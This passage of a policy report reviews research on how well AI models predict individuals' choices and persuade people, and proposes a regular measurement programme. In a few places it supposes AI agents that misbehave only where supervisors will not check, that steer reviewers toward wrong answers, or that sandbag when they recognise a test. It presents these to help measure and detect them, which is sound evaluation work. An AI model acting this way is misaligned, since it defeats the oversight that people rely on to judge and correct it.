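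Live Science asked Centaur's developers about a critical study but had received no response when it published its article. The closest thing to a reply is a later paper by the same lead researchers. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur's training improved its predictions on new tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This answers the criticism that Centaur only memorised its training tasks, but not that it ignores instructions.

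### Assistants and specialised models

The 2026 paper also suggests that turning a language model into a helpful assistant makes it a worse predictor of people. Its dataset, Psych-201, covers 208,021 participants. Binz and colleagues compared "base" models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions or to reason. This extra training almost always made predictions worse. The decline was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation of Alibaba's Qwen models to 0.16 in a recent one. All the models tested were open-weight, so the result may not hold for Claude or ChatGPT.

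Telling these models a participant's age, gender, nationality and education made almost no difference to their predictions. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' results, where predictions based on demographics were barely better than always guessing the most common survey answer, and even a long interview did not improve predictions in the economic games.

Training a model on human data seems to improve its predictions more than giving it a description of the person. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. It predicted individuals' responses correctly 50.4% of the time on average across 29 areas, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. The researchers ran these tests themselves. Chiron also had an advantage because it had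 trained on other people's answers in 25 of the 29 areas. The researchers have published the model, so anyone can use it or check the result.

### Groups and the variety within them

Many uses of choice prediction need only the distribution of answers in a group. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets into a test of this, covering opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. Their score compares a model's forecast with a uniform guess, which gives every answer the same share:

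score = 100 × (1 − error of the forecast ÷ error of the uniform guess)

The error is the share of people who would have to change their answer to make the forecast right. If 70% of people say yes and 30% say no, the uniform guess of 50% each has an error of 20 points. A model that forecasts 62% yes has an error of 8 points and scores 100 × (1 − 8/20) = 60. In practice, the researchers divide by the uniform guess's average error over the whole dataset, because the guess has zero error on a question that splits people evenly.

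The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the uniform guess. Models did best on stated opinions and worse on behavioural choices. They often did worse than the uniform guess on questions about conspiracy theories and manipulative attitudes, perhaps because developers train them not to express such views. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores don't reliably indicate how current models would perform.

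Hu and colleagues also tested Centaur, which scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary assistant version of the same Llama model. Both improved on the base model, so Centaur's training carried over to unfamiliar questions, but less well than general training did.

However, general training lowered scores on questions where opinion was most divided, while raising them by up to 40 points where most people agree. It teaches an assistant to give one good answer, which makes it worse at representing people who disagree.

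Current models can predict survey answers well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had an average error of 3.3 points on one set of new questions, compared with 4.7 for the paper's own specialised model. Simple baselines also do well. On another set, the specialised model had an error of 4.5 points, compared with 5.1 for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6 for using the national result for every group. A low error therefore doesn't show that a model can predict how groups differ. Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of these differences correctly 80.9% of the time, and the statistical model did so 76.8% of the time.

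Religious groups seem especially hard to predict. On SimBench, scores fell by 9.9 points when models answered for people with a particular level of religious practice, and by 1.2 points when they answered for men or women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. In Park and colleagues' study, richer information narrowed the accuracy gap between political groups from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is also how much these groups differ in how consistently they answer. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9.

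There is much less evidence on people outside rich Western countries. Centaur's developers say that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards Western, educated participants, and the interviews covered only English-speaking Americans. SimBench includes participants from more than 130 countries, but all its questions are in English.

### Forecasting the results of experiments

A researcher or campaigner may want to forecast how much a message would change people's behaviour before trying it on anyone. They can use a model to simulate people who see the message and people who don't, then compare the two groups.

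Models often predict the direction of an effect correctly but badly misjudge its size. Park and colleagues simulated five published experiments, on subjects such as how people assign blame. The simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92, though five experiments are too few to make this figure reliable. Even when the model was given the interview and survey answers, the typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. When it was given demographics instead, the effect was 8.2 times too large.

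Much of this happens because the models' simulated people vary too little. Researchers usually report an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. If one group averages 60 on a scale, the other averages 50, and the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 0.5. If a model gets both averages right but its simulated people have a standard deviation of only 5, the effect comes out as 2. A study designed to detect an effect 4.9 times too large would have only about one twenty-fourth of the participants it needed.

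Chiron's developers tried to correct this by training it on artificial respondents who vary as much as real ones. On 25 effects from eight studies outside its training data, Ye and colleagues report an average error of 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for general models. Forecasting no effect every time would probably have been more accurate than the general models, since few psychological experiments find effects above 1. Comparing Chiron with that forecast would be more informative.

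Models can also predict effects that human participants don't show. In one of the five experiments, Park and colleagues found no significant effect among their human participants. Simulations based on demographics and those based on survey answers produced significant effects in opposite directions, while simulations based on interviews correctly produced none.

### Whether models had seen the answers

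Some of these test items were probably in the models' training data, because survey results and psychology papers are widely available online. A model that remembers a result doesn't have to predict it. Hu and colleagues call this an inherent risk, but think that asking for a whole distribution of answers largely avoids it. Their argument is only partly convincing, because polling organisations usually publish results as percentages, the form the test asks for.

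Memorisation is a smaller problem when the test concerns private individuals. Park and colleagues give other researchers access to individual responses only after a review, so a model is unlikely to have read them. The Twin-2K-500 answers have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Models are most likely to have seen the results of the five experiments, because the original papers were already published. The experiment that failed to replicate may show this, because a model that remembered the original finding would expect an effect. But this is only one case, and it could have other explanations.

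### The level of monitoring

Monitoring of choice prediction is at the level of one-off studies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI do not list it among the main risks in their frameworks, and the EU Code's list of capabilities includes forecasting only in general terms. AISI came closest with the reward model in its persuasion study, but did not treat that model's predictions as a capability to track. This grade is provisional because a developer could report a relevant test under another heading in a system card.

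The academic work is close to the next level up. Park and colleagues have tested two generations of models on the same people and propose that the field track their measures over time as benchmarks. But the two models came from different developers, and nobody has committed to testing each new release.

Predicting people's choices can increase influence over them, as AISI's experiment showed. A persuasion test would detect that increase if the chatbot itself used the predictions, but it would miss two other dangers. A propagandist could try out thousands of messages on simulated voters and send only the best, and an AI agent could predict which of its actions a supervisor would check and misbehave only in the others. There is little evidence yet for either danger, and a developer could reasonably say that choice prediction has no agreed path to severe harm. It might also fail OpenAI's requirement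 that a tracked risk be new, because online platforms were predicting choices long before chatbots. The shortage of evidence is a reason to measure the capability before setting a threshold for it.

Choice prediction also has many legitimate uses. Binz and colleagues mention training psychiatrists on simulated patients, testing policies before governments adopt them, and designing better lessons. These uses are good reasons not to restrict the capability, but they aren't reasons to avoid measuring it, and people who use such simulations need to know how accurate the results are.

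Privacy is a more practical obstacle, because a test of individual prediction needs detailed records of real people. Developers can largely overcome it by paying volunteers. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for all 1,052. A developer could reuse these records to test every new model, as long as it kept them out of the training data.

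## How a regular set of measurements could be designed

The most useful regular measurements would be leading indicators, which change before harm occurs. Reports of scams rise only after people have lost money. A model's accuracy at guessing strangers' incomes, however, could rise months before a fraudster uses the model to choose targets. Measuring that accuracy regularly would give the developer time to add safeguards.

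### What a leading indicator needs

The most important requirement is validity, which means that the score has to track the ability that could cause harm. A measure that is easy to count may not track it. Akbulut and colleagues found, for example, that counts of manipulative techniques do not reliably predict how much people change. It would take years to show that changes in a score come before actual harm, because researchers would have to compare scores with later fraud losses or complaints.

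The test must also be repeatable across models. Kirk and colleagues could estimate a trend in relationship-seeking because all their models had answered the same prompts. Their estimate allowed for differences between prompts and between models. Tests with people are harder to repeat because people change. An argument about inflation may be more persuasive after a year of rising prices, whichever model makes it. Testers can correct for this by retesting the same older model alongside each new one. An open-weight model would be best because no company can withdraw or alter the testers' copy.

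The score needs room to rise as models improve. In one experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both had a persuasion success rate of 98.8%, so even a far more persuasive successor could add only 1.2 points. The average size of the shift in opinion still differed between the two models (4.87 for Claude and 5.21 for Gemini), which suggests that a test that has become too easy can sometimes remain useful with a different score.

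The organisation should also state in advance what it will do if the score changes. Google DeepMind has done this for manipulation, but it has not published what result would trigger its response.

### Existing plans

The European Union has planned the most extensive programme of this kind. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots, one of which covers harmful manipulation. The contractors are to build tests and monitor risks continuously. Under the tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they are also to provide thresholds, regular briefings and, on request, studies of how much a model adds to what people can already do. None of the lots is specifically for trait inference or choice prediction, though contractors could cover both under the manipulation lot.

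For the supervision of AI, *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) proposes comparing model generations by how often the models argue against correct answers and how often people give in.

### Five measures

The set below is a proposal built from existing methods, with one measure for each ability.

| Measure | Task | Baseline | Score | How often | People needed |
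|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait inference | Guess volunteers' age, occupation and income from months of their chats, with direct statements deleted | The same guesses from a stranger's chats | Extra percentage points of correct guesses | Every release | Only to build and renew the records |
| Individual choice prediction | Forecast volunteers' survey answers and their choices with real money | The most common answer; a forecast from demographics | Share of the possible improvement achieved | Every release | Only to build and renew the records |
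| Gain from personalisation | Persuade people using their own profile or a stranger's | The stranger's profile | Extra change in belief and action | Once a year | Yes |
| Influence on belief and action | Argue for a set position, then offer a petition or a donation | People who read information cards; a fixed older model | Points on a 100-point scale; extra percentage points who act | Every major release | Yes |
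| Steering of supervisors | Argue for the wrong answer on items that reviewers first judged correctly | Reviewers who judge the items again without advice | Extra percentage points of correct judgements abandoned | Every major release | Yes, with relevant training |

The frequencies reflect the costs that Gausen describes, with automated tests for every release and experiments with people less often.

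For trait inference, the volunteers would report their own traits as the correct answers. Some of their chats should be about other people, to test whether the model mistakes those people's traits for the volunteer's.

The score for choice prediction is:

share achieved = (model's accuracy − baseline) ÷ (person's own consistency − baseline)

If the baseline is right 60% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and people repeat 80% of their own answers, the model scores 50% because it has made half of the possible improvement over the baseline. Unlike normalised accuracy, this score is zero for a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual. Testers should report results for surveys and money choices separately. The general-purpose models would have scored about zero on Park and colleagues' economic games, so scores on that part of the test could rise a lot.

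Personalisation is the hardest of the five to measure because its effect on opinions seems so small. *Ψ-Bench* uses simulated listeners, a cheaper method that could serve as a rough check between the yearly experiments.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with 150 Americans, provides a possible score for influence on action. Its compliance rate is the share of AI-steered decisions in which the participant chose the option the scenario favoured. This rate must be compared with a control group's, because some people would have chosen that option anyway. If 60% choose it with steering and 45% without, the influence is 15 percentage points.

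One conversation can't show how influence builds up, so a slower version of the test could run over several weeks. Data from *Talk2AI* (2026) would help researchers design it. The dataset links over 30,000 turns of persuasive conversation, collected in several waves, to participants' psychological profiles.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 2 points between two models on a 100-point belief scale. The standard deviation of people's ratings is 25. The tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. In a normal distribution, these two choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed for each model is:

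2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 2² = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450

Comparing two models therefore takes 4,900 people. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a 5-point difference takes 392 people per model, while a 1-point difference takes 9,800. Detecting the 0.43 points that AISI found for personal information would take about 53,000 people per group.

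Each of Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments had about 374 people per group. On this scale, a single experiment of that size could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points, and pooling data from three countries would lower that to about 3. A single experiment would therefore probably miss a 2-point increase in how far a new model moved opinion compared with its predecessor.

Measuring actions requires even larger samples than measuring beliefs. When about half the participants sign a petition, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, twice that for beliefs, so detecting a 2-point difference between two models takes 9,800 people per model.

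For a large developer, recruiting enough participants is likely to be harder than paying them. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, half-hour sessions with 2,450 people would cost £14,700. Testing a new model and the fixed older one in three subject areas and three countries would cost about £265,000 and require 44,100 participants. Ideally, these would be people who have not taken part before, so that they don't already know the chatbot has a hidden goal. Recruiting that many for every release by every developer would be difficult.

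Testers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's opinion before the conversation. If opinions before and after correlate at 0.8, this adjustment removes 64% of the variance, and 882 people per model are enough instead of 2,450. A sensible schedule would be to run one core experiment on beliefs for each major release, in the same country and on the same topics, and the full set of measurements once a year. Minor releases would get only the automated tests, so a small improvement in persuasion could go unnoticed for some months.

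### Whether simulated participants can replace people

Experiments with simulated participants are cheap and avoid harming people. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) used models as the sceptics in more than 135,000 persuasion trials for each model tested, including trials with propaganda. An experiment of that size with people would have been impractical and ethically difficult. The paper also argues that models have learned enough about human reasoning from their training text to be valid stand-ins for people.

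The validation studies do not support that argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the ChangeMyView forum, in which one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the posters, the models scored from 0.079 to 0.178, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest.

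The direction of the errors depended on the model. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had failed, so a persuader's score would depend on which model played the listener. Averaging several simulated listeners would not fix this, because the models' judgments matched one another considerably more than they matched people's. Their judgments also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by new material.

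The low scores are a serious weakness whatever their cause, because a simulated listener has to identify what changed somebody's mind. The task is hard, and a human stranger might also struggle with it.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the wider evidence. In 156 psychology and management experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A test that finds an effect almost regardless of whether one exists can't show that a new model has become more dangerous. In the same research, replication of main effects fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive subjects such as race and gender, which matter a good deal in political persuasion.

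Simulations can still add to human data if researchers correct for their errors. One method starts with the average result among the human participants. It then makes an adjustment based on the difference between the model's predictions for those participants and its predictions for a much larger simulated group:

estimate = human average − λ × (prediction for the participants − prediction for the larger group)

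Suppose participants moved 9 points, and the model predicted 14 for them and 15 for the larger group. If λ, the weight given to the simulation, is 0.2, the estimate is 9 − 0.2 × (14 − 15) = 9.2. The model overestimates the participants' change by 5 points, but this error largely cancels because it affects both predictions.

Adding simulated decisions has so far only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. With the same gain, the measurements would need about 2,170 people per model instead of the 2,450.

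Simulations may improve. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener that breaks each message into separate claims, updates an explicit set of beliefs and then writes its reply. Researchers can at least inspect its beliefs at each step and compare it with people, as the paper does with data from 171 participants.

Simulated participants are currently most useful for preparing experiments. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to check whether people from different demographic groups would understand a question the same way. It does this by examining the models' reasoning instead of trusting their answers. Testers could use this method to find confusing questions before paying thousands of people to answer them.

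### Models that hide what they can do

A model that recognises a test may argue less forcefully or deliberately guess wrong. Experiments with people reduce this risk because the person's messages are real, but an instruction to pursue a hidden goal may still look artificial. Testers can word that instruction like an ordinary sales brief. They can also compare the conversations in which the model mentions being tested with the rest. If the scores differ, the higher one is the safer estimate of what the model can do. This comparison would not detect a model that notices the test without mentioning it.

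Safety training can also hide a model's ability, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers and repeat the test on a version of the model without refusal training. They can also give every model the same small amount of practice on similar items. If accuracy jumps from 50% to 75% after a few hundred examples, the model probably had most of the ability already. With much more practice, the test would start to measure what the model can learn.

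Publishing scores with and without safeguards would show what ordinary users encounter and what someone who steals the model or is determined to misuse it could obtain. Outsiders can produce the score without safeguards only if the developer gives them access. The EU Code requires its signatories to give independent evaluators this access in most cases.

### Countries and consent

Akbulut and colleagues compared Britain, India and the United States and found that results from one country can't stand in for results from another. The policies discussed also differed by country, so differences in scores may come partly from the questions. Changes over time within a country are easier to interpret, provided the questions stay the same. A regular programme could therefore test in the same few countries each year and publish each country's results separately. It should also respond to a sharp rise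 in any one country, because an average could hide it.

Experiments on manipulation usually have to mislead people. Akbulut and colleagues worked under an internal ethics board chaired by independent academics. At the end, they explained the study to participants in a video and a text, then checked their understanding with a compulsory quiz. Kirk and colleagues gave similar explanations after their month-long trial and report that 93.2% of participants enjoyed the trial. That is weak evidence that it was harmless, since people can enjoy a chatbot that is bad for them.

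It would be fairer to warn people beforehand that the chatbot may try to persuade them and that some details may be invented. The warning would probably make them more cautious and lower the scores, but testers could still compare models because it would apply to all of them.

Volunteers who share their chats should know that developers will test future models on their records, and they should be able to withdraw. If testers keep earlier models' guesses about each volunteer, they can recalculate past scores without anyone who withdraws. Testers should also remove any facts that could identify relatives and friends mentioned in the chats, who never agreed to take part.

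### Whether measuring would make models better at it

A public benchmark for predicting or influencing people could help developers improve their models at those tasks. This is a strong objection to publishing the data. AISI trained its reward model on records of conversations and how far each one changed the listener's mind. Publishing thousands of such records from a regular test would give others data they could use to train a more persuasive model. Akbulut and colleagues have published their test materials, which helps others repeat the experiments. They also aim to release their data, but transcripts and outcomes carry more of this risk than test materials do.

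The objection is much weaker if the tests are kept private and only the scores are published. The EU tender calls for tests that are private to the Commission, and Gray Swan keeps its questions secret for a related reason. Online platforms also have far more data on people's choices than any benchmark would contain. Outsiders can't check a secret test as easily, but an auditor could inspect the items and rerun a sample.

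Scores alone could still encourage competition. A company might advertise that its model predicts customers' choices better than any rival's, though it would have little reason to advertise its model's ability to mislead supervisors. Testers could reduce the incentive to compete on choice prediction by publishing only whether a model is on or above its expected trend.

### Thresholds based on a change in trend

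A threshold based on the trend requires only a record of earlier scores, while an absolute threshold requires someone to decide how much influence is too much. Google DeepMind has not set a number for that.

Suppose four models released six months apart changed opinions by 9, 9.5, 10 and 10.5 points more than the information cards did. The trend predicts 11 for the next model. If 2,450 people talked to each model and another 2,450 read the cards each time, and the trend continued, the next score would fall within about 2.2 points of the prediction 95% of the time. This range allows for both chance variation and uncertainty in the trend. A score of 14 would therefore trigger an alert, even if the developer had set its absolute threshold at 15.

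With five unrelated measures, about one release in eight would trigger an alert by chance. The first response should therefore be small, such as repeating the test with new participants. If the repeat test gives the same result, the developer could commit to an outside review and to testing its safeguards before a wider release.

Developers could also use forecasts to set the expected trend. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of the EU Code's signatories discussed forecasting when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. The taskforce considered combining the companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. Publishing forecasts before a release would make it harder for a company to claim afterwards that it had expected a sudden jump.

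A trend threshold misses steady growth, because a score that rises by 3 points every year never departs from its trend, however dangerous the models become. If testers keep updating the trend with recent models, even an acceleration soon looks normal. They should therefore compare new models with a fixed earlier period and also keep an absolute limit, even if its first version is only a rough judgement.
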